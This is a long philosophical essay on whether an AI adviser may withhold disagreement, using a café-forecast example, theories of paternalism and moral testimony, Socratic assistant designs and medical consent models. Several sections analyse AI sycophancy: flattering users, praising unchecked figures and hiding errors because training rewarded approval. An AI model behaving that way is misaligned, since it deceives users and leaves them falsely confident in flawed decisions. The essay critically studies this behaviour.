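Galley limits his claim to moral and political beliefs, and he says other considerations can outweigh the duty to persuade. The claim seems easy to extend to a spreadsheet. If it is insulting to assume that Rebecca can't follow the evidence on vaccines, it is at least as insulting to assume that Maya can't follow a sum. It is harder to accept that David, who only came in for coffee, owes Rebecca an argument at all. An adviser who has agreed to comment on someone's forecast owes that person more than David owes Rebecca.

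### What an adviser takes over by keeping quiet

Cholbi (2016) argues in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* that a paternalist who withholds information is trying to regulate the other person's agency as much as one who steers her by action. The paternalist has compared what she would do with the information and without it, and picked the outcome he prefers. This answers the obvious objection to Galley that an AI that says nothing has not interfered, because Maya goes on thinking exactly as she would have without it.

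Cholbi holds that paternalism is wrong because it intrudes on a person's rational will, which he divides into three powers. Recognition is the power to see an option as worth considering, discrimination is the power to weigh options and choose among them, and satisfaction is the power to carry out the choice. In his example, a recovered alcoholic wants her adult son not to drink. She could try to keep him ignorant of alcohol and its appeal, which would interfere with recognition. She could exaggerate its dangers, which would interfere with discrimination. If he had already decided not to drink, she could hide a message from a hard-drinking friend inviting him to a bar, which would interfere only with satisfaction. Hiding the message is the least serious intrusion because it serves a goal that her son chose. When she distorts his reasons for choosing, she takes over more of what makes him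 a distinct agent.

An AI could interfere with each of Maya's powers. If it knew she could test the café as a weekend stall while keeping her job, but didn't tell her because it thought she needed a clean break, she might never consider the option. If it hid the tax because it thought the café would be good for her, the café would look more attractive than it is. If it wrote her a deliberately vague resignation letter, it would only obstruct a choice she had already made. Cholbi's ranking suggests that withholding an objection can be a deeper intrusion than clumsy obstruction, even though Maya is more likely to notice and resent the obstruction.

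### Does a flattering answer count as paternalism?

These arguments concern advisers who hold back for the other person's sake or because they distrust her. It is less clear that they apply to sycophancy. The most exact test comes from work on epistemic paternalism, which Alvin Goldman introduced to philosophy in 1991. Goldman began with the plausible norm that someone who controls the evidence on a question should, from a purely epistemic point of view, give the inquirer everything relevant that she can pass on at negligible cost (quoted in full in Joshi 2025, *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*). He argued that this norm has exceptions, because people sometimes reach the truth more reliably with less evidence.

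Jackson (2021), in *What's Epistemic about Epistemic Paternalism?*, condenses this into a definition with three conditions: withholding evidence from someone, without her consent, to make it more likely that she believes truths or avoids errors. She finds this definition too narrow in two ways. An interferer might aim at something other than true belief, such as knowledge or better-justified beliefs, and might influence someone's thinking by means other than withholding evidence. A teacher can stress the simplicity of one theory and never mention that its rival explains more. A doctor can change a patient's choice by changing the order in which she describes the treatments. Someone can even interfere by supplying evidence, as when they tell a patient a diagnosis she has asked not to hear.

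Jackson therefore defines epistemic paternalism more broadly, as intentionally and significantly interfering with someone's inquiry, without her consent, for her own epistemic good. She admits that "significantly" and "consent" still need work. The table shows how her definition applies to three cases in which the AI fails to mention the tax.

| | Silence to prevent a bad inference | Silence to spare her feelings | Sycophantic praise |
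|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | The AI expects Maya to overreact to the tax and wrongly conclude that the café can't work | The AI expects the news to upset her | The AI calls the forecast sound because training rewarded answers that users liked |
| Intentional and significant interference? | Yes | Yes | Significant, but perhaps not intentional |
| Without consent? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| For her epistemic good? | Yes | No, for her comfort | No, for approval or revenue |
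| Result | Epistemic paternalism | Ordinary paternalism | Neither |

Sycophantic praise comes close to meeting the first condition. If the AI noticed the tax, it withheld evidence. If it never checked, it still gave Maya a misleading reason for confidence, which Jackson's wider definition can cover. Maya hasn't consented in either case, but the praise doesn't meet the definition's condition on motive.

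The best explanation of sycophancy is that developers train systems on what people like, and people like agreement. This has little to do with the user's good. Simanaitis Says (2026) quotes a letter to *Science* in which the biologist Shaoshuai Meng calls sycophancy "a predictable by-product of reinforcement signals derived from user preference". The role of revenue is harder to establish. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of companion AI research, warns that companies may have an incentive to maximise engagement at the expense of users' flourishing, but presents the risks it infers from such incentives as hypotheses to test. There is also evidence of direct pressure from customers. Eisikovits and Turner (2026), in *AI chatbots can prioritize flattery over facts*, recall that when OpenAI replaced an enthusiastically agreeable model in the summer of 2025, so many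 subscribers complained that the company restored access to it.

Someone might reply that an AI has no motives and that the definition shouldn't depend on them. Philosophers disagree about how much intention matters. Jackson thinks accidental paternalism is impossible, while Cholbi compares paternalism to cruelty, which people can commit without meaning to. But even Cholbi's paternalist is trying to make someone better off, and a system that has learned only to win approval isn't trying to do that, even unknowingly. Developers who just let approval ratings shape a system would not be paternalists either. They would be if they trained it to reassure users because they thought reassurance was good for them, and its soothing answers would then carry out their policy.

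### What flattery does wrong instead

Withholding disagreement is paternalistic when it is done to protect the other person, but most sycophancy is not paternalistic. This does not excuse sycophancy, since a paternalist at least has the other person's interests in mind.

The philosophers Turner and Eisikovits, who published a paper on sycophancy in *AI and Ethics* in 2026, classify it as a vice in Aristotle's sense. According to the announcement of a talk by Turner at Bentley University's *Philosophy Research Colloquium*, they distinguish the obsequious sycophant from the flattering one and argue that AI can be both. In Aristotle's *Ethics*, the obsequious person aims only to be pleasant, while the flatterer is pleasant in order to gain something. A system that has simply learned to please resembles the obsequious person. If a company keeps it that way because pleased customers renew their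 subscriptions, the company looks more like the flatterer.

Withholding disagreement usually also involves at least one of three more familiar wrongs. One is deception. If the AI tells Maya that her figures look sound when it has found a mistake in them, or has not looked, it gives her a false belief about the figures or about whether it checked them. In Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, Turner said that sycophancy deprives the flattered person of truth. He added that users subconsciously see a computer as more objective than a human, so they may discount its compliments less than a salesman's.

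Another possible charge is manipulation. Someone who chooses words for their effect on Maya, without regard to whether they give her good reasons, is manipulating her rather than advising her. This charge fits a company that deliberately uses praise to keep her subscribing better than it fits a system with no plan of its own. Neglect requires no plan. Maya asked for comments on a forecast, and an adviser who accepts that task but doesn't read the figures has let her down, whatever its motives. Neglect may be the most useful of the three charges against an AI, because anyone can establish it by comparing the answer with the spreadsheet.

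### What agreement is worth as evidence

Another objection to sycophancy doesn't depend on the adviser's motives. People ask for a second opinion partly to find out whether they are right, and an adviser who agrees with nearly everyone can't tell them.

Suppose half of all café plans are good and half are bad, and Maya has no idea whether hers is good. An AI approves 90 per cent of good plans and 80 per cent of bad ones. Out of 1,000 plans, it will approve 450 good ones and 400 bad. If it approves Maya's, the chance her plan is good is 450 out of 850, or about 53 per cent. She began at 50 per cent, so she has learned almost nothing. If the AI had approved only 20 per cent of bad plans, its approval would have raised the chance to 450 out of 550, or about 82 per cent.

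The same result follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Written in odds, it says:

odds after approval = odds before × (approval rate for good plans ÷ approval rate for bad plans)

The ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125, for the first AI and 0.9 ÷ 0.2, or 4.5, for the second. Both respond warmly to good plans equally often, so the ratios differ only because the first AI responds warmly to bad plans more often.

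A measured figure falls between the two. Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 leading models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a conflict. They used cases in which human readers largely agreed that the poster was at fault. On average, the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51 per cent of these cases, Scientific American reports. The study covered personal conflicts rather than business plans, the forum's readers can be wrong, and newer models have replaced those tested. But 51 per cent is a reasonable guess at how often an agreeable adviser approves bad plans, so the table includes it. Every row assumes that the adviser approves 90 per cent of good plans.

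| Bad plans approved | Chance the plan is good after approval | Chance the plan is good after criticism |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 53% | 33% |
| 51% | 64% | 17% |
| 20% | 82% | 11% |

Suppose that Maya will leave her job only if she thinks the plan has at least a 70 per cent chance of being good. The most agreeable adviser is useless to her, because neither its approval nor its criticism could raise her estimate to 70 per cent. Asking more advisers like it would hardly help. Even if three of them judged the plan independently and all approved, her estimate would rise only to about 59 per cent, well below what it would be after approval from one adviser who approved few bad plans.

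Useless advice would do limited harm if people recognised it, but Maya sees only the answer she receives, not the ones the AI gives to people with worse plans. If she mistakes the most agreeable adviser for the most discerning, she will be 82 per cent confident in a plan that merits 53. Schneier on Security's *AI Chatbots and Trust* (2026) describes a study whose participants couldn't tell sycophantic responses from objective ones and judged them equally neutral. Maya can hardly judge how far to trust the AI when she can't tell its flattery from its assessments.

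The calculation favours an adviser whose response depends on the quality of the plan, not one that simply disagrees more often. An adviser that criticised 90 per cent of bad plans and 80 per cent of good ones would be just as uninformative as one that rarely criticised any, and its criticism would lower Maya's chance only from 50 per cent to 47. The argument also assumes that she and the adviser share a standard for judging plans. This is true of whether the figures add up, but much less clearly true of how much security she ought to want.

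### Kindness, timing and the user's wishes

If the AI spares Maya's feelings by not mentioning the tax missing from her forecast, she will still get the bill later. A defender of keeping quiet can say that people need encouragement, and that Maya may already be frightened, so a list of faults could end a project that would have survived them. Ordinary paternalism requires this kind of benevolent motive, and doctors long used much the same reasoning to keep bad news from patients. Concern for her feelings can justify a good deal of tact. The AI can begin with what is right about the forecast, present the tax as an easy thing to miss and help her correct it.

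Warmth and agreement may be hard to separate in practice. Meng warns in a letter that making systems less sycophantic could also make them seem less empathetic. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* supports this worry with a test of the reverse change. The study gave original models and versions trained for warmth the same questions, with and without a wrong answer that the user claimed to believe, to separate mistakes caused by the user's belief from mistakes the model would have made anyway. The finding is a reason for developers to test warm models for candour, but it doesn't show that a kind adviser has to withhold disagreement.

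Timing is a better reason for silence, but it usually justifies only a delay. Galley imagines that Rebecca's diner is full of hungry football fans and she has six tables to serve. David would do well to leave her alone then, and his silence would show consideration rather than distrust. If Maya mentions her forecast while asking for help with a family emergency, the adviser can leave the tax until later, as long as it comes up before she resigns. An adviser who postpones a warning until the other person can no longer use it has withheld it, as Mill's bystander would if he waited until the man was halfway across the bridge.

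The most serious of these objections is that the user may have asked not to hear disagreement. Consent can make silence respectful, and for Cholbi it also removes the charge of paternalism, because we are then acting on the person's own judgement about how to treat her. If Maya knowingly asks not to hear criticism of her figures and the AI criticises them anyway to make her beliefs more accurate, the AI may be the epistemic paternalist, like the person who reveals an unwanted diagnosis. On Jackson's wider definition, therefore, voicing disagreement can be paternalistic as well as withholding it.

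People can also consent to candour in advance. Cholbi mentions psychiatric patients who agree while well to treatment they may resist when ill, an arrangement called a Ulysses contract. Maya could do a milder version of this by telling the AI, before she becomes attached to a particular shop, to keep pointing out mistakes even if she later asks it to be supportive.

### Interfering for the sake of true belief

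So far, respect for Maya and concern for the truth have supported the same conclusion. They diverge if one accepts that promoting true belief can justify interfering with her inquiry. Bernal and Axtell (2020), in *Epistemic Paternalism*, describe Goldman's main examples. Judges keep a defendant's criminal record from jurors, who might give it too much weight, and scientists run blinded experiments so that their expectations can't affect the results. In both cases, people reason better because someone has protected them from their own biases.

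Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij defended such practices in a 2013 book. He argues that they need not conflict with autonomy, because their purpose is often to help people form informed beliefs. He also sets two conditions. The alignment condition, as Jackson explains it, requires that epistemic and other reasons not conflict, so that, for example, both permit the interference. The burden-of-proof condition places a further demand on those who would interfere.

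Suppose the AI correctly gives Maya's café a 70 per cent chance of lasting three years, and also knows that a similar café nearby has just failed. That news should lower her estimate by only a couple of points, but it is so vivid that she would drop to 40 per cent. Her belief would be closer to the truth if the AI hid the story, so Goldman's reasoning gives it an epistemic case for doing so. Candour requires telling her, at least if she asks what the AI knows about cafés in the area. For someone who values only true belief, candour is one method among others. On this view, the AI should mention the tax because that makes her beliefs more accurate, and if a frightening exaggeration did this better, there would be an epistemic case for that too. Ahlstrom-Vij's alignment condition would presumably rule out the exaggeration, but only because there are moral reasons against lying.

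The courtroom is a poor model for this kind of advice. Bernal and Axtell point out that people who become jurors or scientists consent to having some information kept from them. If so, Goldman's best examples may not be paternalistic. Maya has not agreed to any such rule. Jackson adds that a judge's main purpose is usually to convict the guilty and free the innocent, not to improve the jurors' beliefs for their own sake. Interference looks much harder to defend when only the belief is at stake. Jackson borrows an example from Emma Bullock in which someone secretly plays physics lectures to a sleeping person who has no interest in physics. The sleeper gains knowledge, but most people would think she had been wronged.

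Withholding disagreement also raises the question of who is in a position to interfere, which Croce, in *Epistemic Paternalism and Epistemic Authority*, says philosophers have largely neglected. One of Croce's examples is a health department that requires doctors to use prediction models so that they won't overestimate their own diagnostic skill. A department can study how such a rule affects many doctors before imposing it, whereas an AI deciding what to hide from Maya is guessing how one person will react.

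The AI would also have to guess what else the evidence affects. Pieces of evidence interact, so withholding one to correct a particular belief can distort others. Joshi calls these effects "epistemic spillovers" and concludes that a paternalist needs an exceptionally strong epistemic position, which few people ever have. Maya might learn little about her own prospects from the failed café but a lot about a landlord she is about to sign with. The AI can't know this unless she has told it everything she is using the information for.

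These objections don't rule out one mild form of steering, which is choosing the order of the points. Any list has to begin with something, and Jackson suggests that using the order that best helps the listener understand may be a justified "epistemic nudge". The AI can put the tax first and the failed café near the end, and say that it thinks the café failed for reasons that don't apply to her. She may still give the story too much weight, but she can ask about it, whereas a juror can't ask about evidence the judge has excluded.

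## Disagreement about values, and the case for questions instead of verdicts

Many people would say that an adviser may correct someone's facts but should not correct their values. An adviser can point out the tax missing from Maya's forecast without judging how she lives, but telling her that she undervalues financial security would be such a judgment.

Much of the disagreement about security may be factual. Maya may care little about savings because she believes she could get her old job back within a month, or because she has never been short of money and expects not to mind it. Either belief could be wrong, and the AI can question it just as it questions the tax. It can also point out when two of her aims conflict, for instance if she never wants to borrow from her family but a few bad months under her plan would force her to. She and the AI disagree purely about values only if she understands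 the risk, predicts her own reactions fairly well and still accepts the risk.

Some of these disagreements are moral. How much risk Maya takes with her own money is mostly up to her, but if half the savings belong to her partner, she also has to consider what she owes someone else. Philosophers have focused on the moral cases in their debate about moral testimony, which means telling someone that an act is right or wrong.

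### Taking a moral view on trust

Suppose Maya asks an AI whether it would be wrong to put the joint savings into the café without consulting her partner. The AI says yes without giving a reason, and she believes it. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) calls an unexplained answer like this "pure" moral testimony. Hills accepts that we may trust other people about facts, such as whether animals can suffer, and that we may take moral advice if we assess it critically. She objects to moral judgements that rest entirely on someone else's, as she had earlier in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009).

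Hills allows that Maya may now know that it would be wrong. What she lacks is moral understanding, which means grasping why it would be wrong. Hills defines this grasp as a set of six abilities. Maya has it if she can:

- follow someone else's explanation of why it would be wrong;
- explain this in her own words;
- reach the conclusion when given only the reason, which is that her partner owns half the money and would share the loss;
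- supply the reason when given only the conclusion;
- reach the right conclusion in a similar case, such as a lease that would make her partner liable for the rent;
- supply the reason in that similar case.

Like swimming, these abilities come from practice, so an adviser usually can't teach them in a sentence. Hills thinks they are worth having because they help a person judge new cases correctly and let her act for the right reasons. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because somebody told him to does the right thing, but in Hills's view his action has no moral worth. Hills allows that people with poor moral judgement may do better to follow a reliable adviser than to work things out alone, just as someone who knows he won't stop at one glass of wine shouldn't try to copy a temperate person who does.

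Sliwa's *In defense of moral testimony* (2012) argues that relying on moral testimony is no more suspect than relying on any other kind. In one of her examples, an engaged couple wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more for the wedding. They know the parents would agree, so they aren't short of facts, but they have a financial interest in the answer and ask a friend whose judgement they trust. People also seek advice because somebody else is better at making a particular distinction. Sliwa compares spotting unfairness to reading an X-ray, which takes practice that not everyone has had. In both situations, she thinks, one may accept the answer without working it out again. Someone who suspects her own bias and then reconsiders good advice risks letting that bias affect her decision after all.

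Sliwa therefore needs another explanation of why some examples of moral testimony seem odd. A man who phones a friend to ask whether saving a drowning child is worth a ruined suit is disturbing because he doesn't already know. When a woman decides on a friend's word that eating meat is wrong, the problem is that thoughtful people disagree about meat and another friend might have told her the opposite. A timid wife who lets her husband settle every moral question has given up making her own moral decisions, which is worse than accepting a belief. Sliwa finds the same faults outside ethics. For example, if experts disagree about whether a Monet is genuine, its owner can't establish that it is by picking one of them to believe.

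Hills agrees that these factors explain some of the unease but leaves open whether they explain all of it. She points out that if the only worry were that moral judgements are unreliable, we should distrust our own as much as other people's, yet we still feel we ought to think the matter through ourselves. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) replies that this may make testimony less than ideal but gives no one a reason to disregard it, since a person who knows what is right without knowing why is still better off than one who knows neither.

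Testimony may also convey more than a conclusion. In *Changing Minds and Hearts*, Sliwa describes Sara, who looks after two toddlers all day and feels guilty for resenting her husband's demands in the evening. A friend remarks that her husband isn't the only one working. This gives Sara a new way of seeing her days, in which her exhaustion makes sense and her resentment has some justification. Sliwa calls this "hermeneutical advice". *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* also argues that testimony can be a source of moral understanding, provided the speaker and listener cooperate and the listener doesn't merely accept what she hears.

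### Telling Maya that she undervalues security

Hills's account explains why it would do Maya little good for the AI to tell her only that she undervalues security. If a landlord offered her a second shop a year later, she wouldn't know whether the same concern applied. To judge that, she would need the AI to give its reasons, and she would need to weigh them herself.

By Sliwa's standard, one adviser's word can't settle how much security Maya should want. Sensible people disagree about that, as they do about meat, and a differently trained system might have told her she was being too cautious. This is so even though Sliwa might seem to give Maya more reason than Hills does to accept the verdict, since Maya badly wants the café and the AI has no stake in it. Hills and Sliwa disagree about moral testimony in general, but both give Maya reason not to adopt the AI's view of security merely because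 the AI holds it.

Sliwa and Hills differ over the partner's money. Few people doubt that she should ask her partner before risking it, and she has an obvious interest in believing she needn't. Sliwa would let her accept the AI's answer and stop there, because more reflection might only produce an excuse. Hills would also want her to ask, but would think something was missing if she did so only because the AI told her to.

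The AI can say what it thinks without conflicting with either philosopher's argument, since both concern what Maya does with the opinion after hearing it. If the AI gives its reasons, its opinion is the sort of advice Hills thinks a virtuous person will gladly discuss. The AI could also do what Sara's friend did and offer a new description, perhaps that savings would let Maya leave a bad landlord. That may help her more than a verdict would, but it may also influence her more, since on Sliwa's account a new perspective changes what a person notices and feels as well as what she believes.

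### Two designs for an adviser without verdicts

If understanding is what matters, an adviser might help Maya reason without giving its own verdict. Philosophers proposed two versions of this idea before conversational AI became common.

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, describe software that asks what the user cares about, gathers the relevant facts and ranks her options by how well they fit her values. Its advice always takes the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this."

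Suppose Maya consults such an adviser. It asks about her priorities, and she puts running her own business first and never borrowing from her family second. It reports that the high-street shop would take all her savings, so if takings were weak, she would have to borrow within seven months. A smaller unit would leave her enough savings for eight months of living costs. The adviser concludes, "If those are your priorities, the smaller unit fits them better." Maya says she would hate the smaller unit. The adviser suggests that independence may matter to her even more than she first said, and offers to run the comparison again.

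Giubilini and Savulescu welcome disagreement between the user and the AI adviser. When the advice seems wrong, the user can revise her principles, her judgement about the case, or both, until they fit together. In their example, someone who wants to be as altruistic as a strict utilitarian learns that he should give away half his income, and decides to give a third instead.

The advice still depends on more than the user's values, because ranking those values doesn't determine how much each one counts. Suppose the adviser scores the two sites out of ten as follows.

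| | Independence | Not borrowing | Total if independence counts for 60% | Total if independence counts for 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-street shop | 9 | 3 | 6.6 | 7.2 |
| Smaller unit | 6 | 8 | 6.8 | 6.6 |

Both sets of weights put independence first, as Maya did, but they produce opposite recommendations. The smaller unit scores higher if independence counts for less than 62.5 per cent, and the high-street shop scores higher if it counts for more. An adviser that picks the weights itself has decided how much security she should want, while appearing only to apply her values. To avoid this, it would have to show her the weights and let her change them.

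An AI adviser could also reach a conclusion a person likes by reasoning she rejects. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) treats agreement with a person's decision and agreement with her reasoning as separate influences on whether she relies on an AI adviser. Participants completed a standard values questionnaire and chose among three advisers' replies to each of eight dilemmas.

Giubilini and Savulescu don't want an entirely neutral adviser either. They would have moral experts install filters so that it never recommended killing or stealing, and they hope it might even become a "persuader".

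Lara and Deckers (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, object that this adviser leaves the user too passive. Once she has chosen her values, she only has to accept or reject the result. She needn't understand how her values led to it, and she has little reason to question them. In their alternative, which has no stored list of values, the user proposes a solution first, the assistant tests it through questions, and she makes the final decision. The assistant checks whether her factual claims have support, whether her terms are clear, whether her argument is valid and whether she has overlooked well-known positions on the issue. It can also warn her that she is too tired to decide well.

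Suppose Maya tells this assistant that she is putting everything into the café because security is for people who are afraid of life. It asks what she means by security, and she says a salary. It asks whether savings that let her leave a bad landlord would count too, and she supposes they would. It asks whether she would advise a friend with a child to do the same as her, and she says no, because the friend might never recover from a loss. "How would you recover from one?" it asks. Maya realises she has never worked this out, and goes away to do it.

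Lara and Deckers have several reasons for wanting an AI system to withhold moral verdicts. They think that computers lack the emotional sensitivity moral judgement requires, that people who outsource moral decisions lose the skill of making them, and that a machine issuing answers would discourage the dissent that moral progress depends on. Someone who rejects their view of computers could still accept the other two reasons. In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara (2021) restates the aim as strengthening people's ability to decide reflectively, and opposes using the technology to influence behaviour directly.

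A general-purpose language model can now play this role with suitable instructions. In the experiment reported in *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (2026), students discussed climate change with an assistant that asked Socratic questions, pressed them for evidence and raised counter-arguments they had missed, but would not make the decision for them. The students had a set of agreed sources to check it against and a briefing that a fluent answer isn't always correct, while few people who ask an AI about a café have either of these.

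### Choosing what to mention

Both designs assume that an adviser can supply information and leave the evaluation to the user. Marion Vorms, a philosopher who studies expert testimony, has examined the fine boundary between informing and prescribing. According to Bernal and Axtell's summary of an earlier chapter of hers, experts can cross this boundary by imprinting their own values on an audience, but also in less obvious ways that arise from how pieces of evidence depend on one another.

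Barberousse and Vorms (2025), in *What is good scientific expertise for decision-making?*, use the example of a courtroom witness to explain part of the difficulty. A witness promises to tell the whole truth, but nobody could tell all of it, so she selects what seems relevant. Her listeners know this, so they infer that what she mentions matters and that she isn't holding back anything else that matters. If she leaves out an event because she doesn't see its importance, a judge may conclude that it never happened.

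A judge knows the case better than an ordinary witness does and can ask her further questions. But the judge often can't tell what follows from a scientist's finding, so Barberousse and Vorms place most of the responsibility for relevance on the expert.

An AI is in much the same position when it tells Maya, truthfully, that many new cafés close early. She will take this to mean that hers may well close too, but how likely that is depends on how closely she resembles the owners who failed. If most of them had never worked in catering and she has managed a café for ten years, the figure is much less relevant to her than it seems. Leaving it out would also imply something, that the AI saw no special reason for concern. Even a question about how she would pay the rent after six bad months implies that six bad months are worth planning for.

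Any selection of facts has some influence, but some selections are fairer than others. Barberousse and Vorms hold that good communication puts decision-makers in the best position to decide by their own preferences, not the expert's. The AI can ask Maya what she is trying to settle, choose facts that bear on it, and explain why it mentioned the closure rate and how far it applies to her. She can then question its choice of facts, which is easier in a conversation than in a courtroom.

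### Experiments with AI that asks

In 2023, Valdemar Danry and colleagues tested whether an AI helps people more by asking than by explaining. They showed 204 participants statements on divisive social issues and had them judge whether the reasoning was valid. The AI explained to some participants what was wrong, and gave others the same information as a question. People who got questions were better at spotting flawed reasoning than people who got explanations or no help. The AI was always correct, though, so its questions always pointed participants in the right direction.

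*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) covers a longer study, in which participants discussed possible fake news with an AI over four weeks. The researchers measured how accurately people judged items before the AI helped them. The dialogues reduced belief in misinformation but built no lasting skill at detecting it. Unaided accuracy varied with what the AI tended to do in the conversations, as these figures for 48 people show.

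| What the AI did | Correlation with unaided accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Asked guided questions | 0.46 | 0.001 |
| Prompted reflection on progress | 0.34 | 0.019 |
| Asked broad questions | 0.29 | 0.046 |
| Gave away the answer at the start | −0.31 | 0.035 |
| Cross-verified claims | −0.35 | 0.016 |
| Compared claims with known facts | −0.40 | 0.005 |

The pattern favours questions, but it is only a correlation. An AI may ask more guided questions of people who already reason well and give answers to people who are struggling. Testing several strategies on a small group also produces some low p-values by chance. A standard correction for six tests lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.008, and only the results for guided questions and comparison with known facts would meet it.

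Questions can also change how people regard the adviser. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), participants who received AI-generated questions about the AI's suggestions trusted it less afterwards (p = 0.032) and found the system less complex (p = 0.008), while their view of its accuracy hardly changed. The researchers suggest that the questions made people more critical of the recommendations. Whether this is an improvement or a loss depends on whether participants had trusted the system too much before, which a drop in trust alone doesn't show.

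A further possibility is that a style of advice leaves people equally good at a task but tilts their answers in one direction. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports an experiment designed to detect this. The researchers assigned participants in the UK, 290 of whom remained in the analysis, to work without AI, with an AI recommendation in one of three forms, or with evidence to explore and no recommendation. Each participant judged whether a theme was present in a text. The researchers then calculated two quantities from the hit rate *H*, the share of present themes that a person reported, and the false-alarm rate *F*, the share of absent ones that she reported anyway:

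sensitivity = *Z(H)* − *Z(F)*

criterion = −½ [*Z(H)* + *Z(F)*]

*Z* converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. Sensitivity measures how well someone tells the two kinds of text apart, and the criterion measures how reluctant they are to say yes. Suppose one group has a hit rate of 84 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 16 per cent, while another has rates of 93 and 31 per cent. Both have a sensitivity of about 2, but the second group's criterion is about −0.5 instead of 0 because its members say yes more readily. An AI's questions could similarly leave Maya no better at telling good plans from bad ones but more inclined to call any plan bad, and counting her correct answers could easily miss that change.

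Researchers can score answers about invalid arguments, fake news and themes in a text because those questions have right answers, unlike the question of how much security Maya should want. The evidence for asking questions therefore comes mostly from problems like the tax, where the AI could simply have told her the answer. Much less of it comes from disagreements about values, even though philosophers recommend asking questions mainly for those disagreements.

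### Three difficulties with asking

The Socratic assistant gave Maya no opinion, but its questions weren't neutral. Three of the four pushed her towards caution, and it never asked what she would lose by staying in her present job for another ten years. Some of Lara and Deckers's sample questions contain verdicts, such as "Are you aware that both assertions are contradictory?" If the AI had said that the plan leaves her too exposed, she could have asked why or told it that it was wrong. A question is harder to argue with, and she may leave believing that she reached the conclusion alone. Lara and Deckers count this as an advantage, since people are prouder of decisions that feel like their own and so more likely to act on them. But when the assistant already has a conclusion in mind, that pride is partly based on a mistake about where the conclusion came from.

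Other questions are honest. The AI doesn't know whether Maya's sister has offered to cover the rent, and the answer could change its assessment. A useful test is whether the AI would accept either answer. If it would accept only one, it already has a view and should state it.

The position is harder to defend when Maya asks directly, "Do you think I'm risking too much?" Replying "What do you think?" withholds something she asked for. If the AI has a view and withholds it without her agreement so that she will reason better, that is epistemic paternalism. Students have accepted that a teacher may make them work for the answer, but Maya hasn't agreed to that. She may also have been going over the question for two years and want help to stop deliberating, which Sliwa considers a good use of advice. Patients who ask what the doctor would do are often in a similar situation.

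A defender of the Socratic assistant could answer that some people who ask for a verdict are trying to hand over the decision, like the timid wife in Sliwa's example. If someone asks an AI to settle every choice she faces, it has good reason to turn some of the questions back to her. But a single request for an opinion is weak evidence that someone is trying to hand over the decision. The AI can tell Maya that it would keep a larger reserve, explain why, add that many sensible people would not, and still leave the choice to her. If it has no view, it can say so.

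Questions are least useful when the user lacks a fact. Lara and Deckers borrow Plato's image of Socrates as a midwife who helps other people give birth to their own knowledge, but questions can't draw out a tax rate that Maya doesn't know. If the AI asks whether she has included all her taxes, she may sincerely say yes and be wrong. Someone asking whether two medicines are safe together needs the answer even more urgently. Giving answers may teach people less, as the fake-news correlations suggest, but Maya is trying to open a café, not learn accounting. Lara and Deckers themselves want their assistant to say when a judgement has no factual basis. The AI can tell Maya about the tax in one sentence and then ask how many bad months she is prepared to live through, which only she can answer.

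## How medicine lets a doctor recommend while the patient decides

Patients often ask their doctor what she would do in their place, much as Maya asked the AI whether she was risking too much. Until fairly recently, many doctors told their patients too little for them to ask. In 1961 Oken surveyed 219 American physicians, and 90 per cent preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. *Promoting patient participation in the cancer consultation* (1999) explains that doctors believed the news would make patients worse by causing fear and loss of hope. When researchers repeated the survey with 264 physicians in 1979, all accepted that patients had a right to know the diagnosis, and 97 per cent preferred to tell them, according to Shutzberg (2021) in *The Doctor as Parent, Partner, Provider… or Comrade?*.

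Respect for patients was only part of the reason. Doctors had also become more afraid of lawsuits, professional bodies had published guidelines on disclosure, and cancer treatment had improved. Better treatment alone might have changed a benevolent doctor's mind about disclosure, since bad news does less harm when the disease can be treated.

American courts moved in the same direction. Before the 1970s, they judged a doctor's disclosures by the medical profession's own standards. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a federal appeals court held that patients have the right to decide where their interests lie, and that doctors must therefore explain the alternatives and their hazards. In 1986, a California court added that a competent patient does not need anyone's approval to refuse treatment. These rulings did not settle whether a doctor who has explained the options should also recommend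 one.

### One decision, four kinds of doctor

Emanuel and Emanuel, in *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (1992), compare four ideals of the doctor's role. Their example is a 43-year-old woman with a 3.5 cm breast cancer that has not reached her lymph nodes. She has recently divorced and gone back to work as a legal aide to support herself. She can have the whole breast removed, or only the lump followed by radiation, and survival is the same either way. She must also decide whether to have chemotherapy, which had an uncertain benefit for women like her in 1992. The chemotherapy decision is preference-sensitive, because the best choice depends partly on how she weighs months of treatment against a small and doubtful gain.

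A doctor following the paternalistic model tells his patient that radiation is preferable and that he has already asked the radiation therapist to see her. He adds that recent studies support chemotherapy, and that a few months of hardship are worth the possible extra years. He assumes that they share a standard of what is good for her, so she only has to assent.

The informative doctor gives her the figures. About 80 per cent of women survive ten years with either treatment for the breast, but if she has the lump removed without radiation, the cancer has a 30 to 40 per cent chance of returning there. Individual studies have found that chemotherapy doesn't improve overall survival, while a review of all of them has found that it does. He mentions some clinical trials she could join and offers any further information she wants, but he doesn't recommend a treatment. In this model, the patient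 already knows what she values and lacks only facts, and her autonomy means having control over the decision. She also learns that the evidence on chemotherapy conflicts, which the paternalistic doctor left out.

In the interpretive model, autonomy means self-understanding. The doctor gives her much the same information but assumes that her values may be unclear even to her. After talking with her, he suggests that she wants to fight the cancer without losing her self-image or spending all her time in hospital. These goals point to radiation but not chemotherapy, and he asks whether he has understood her.

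The deliberative doctor also discusses which values she ought to act on. He tells her that she should have radiation and that her best course on chemotherapy is to join a trial. He says she would get excellent care in the trial and would help future patients, as earlier volunteers helped her. He mentions that he isn't involved in the trial himself. Emanuel and Emanuel describe the autonomy he promotes as moral self-development.

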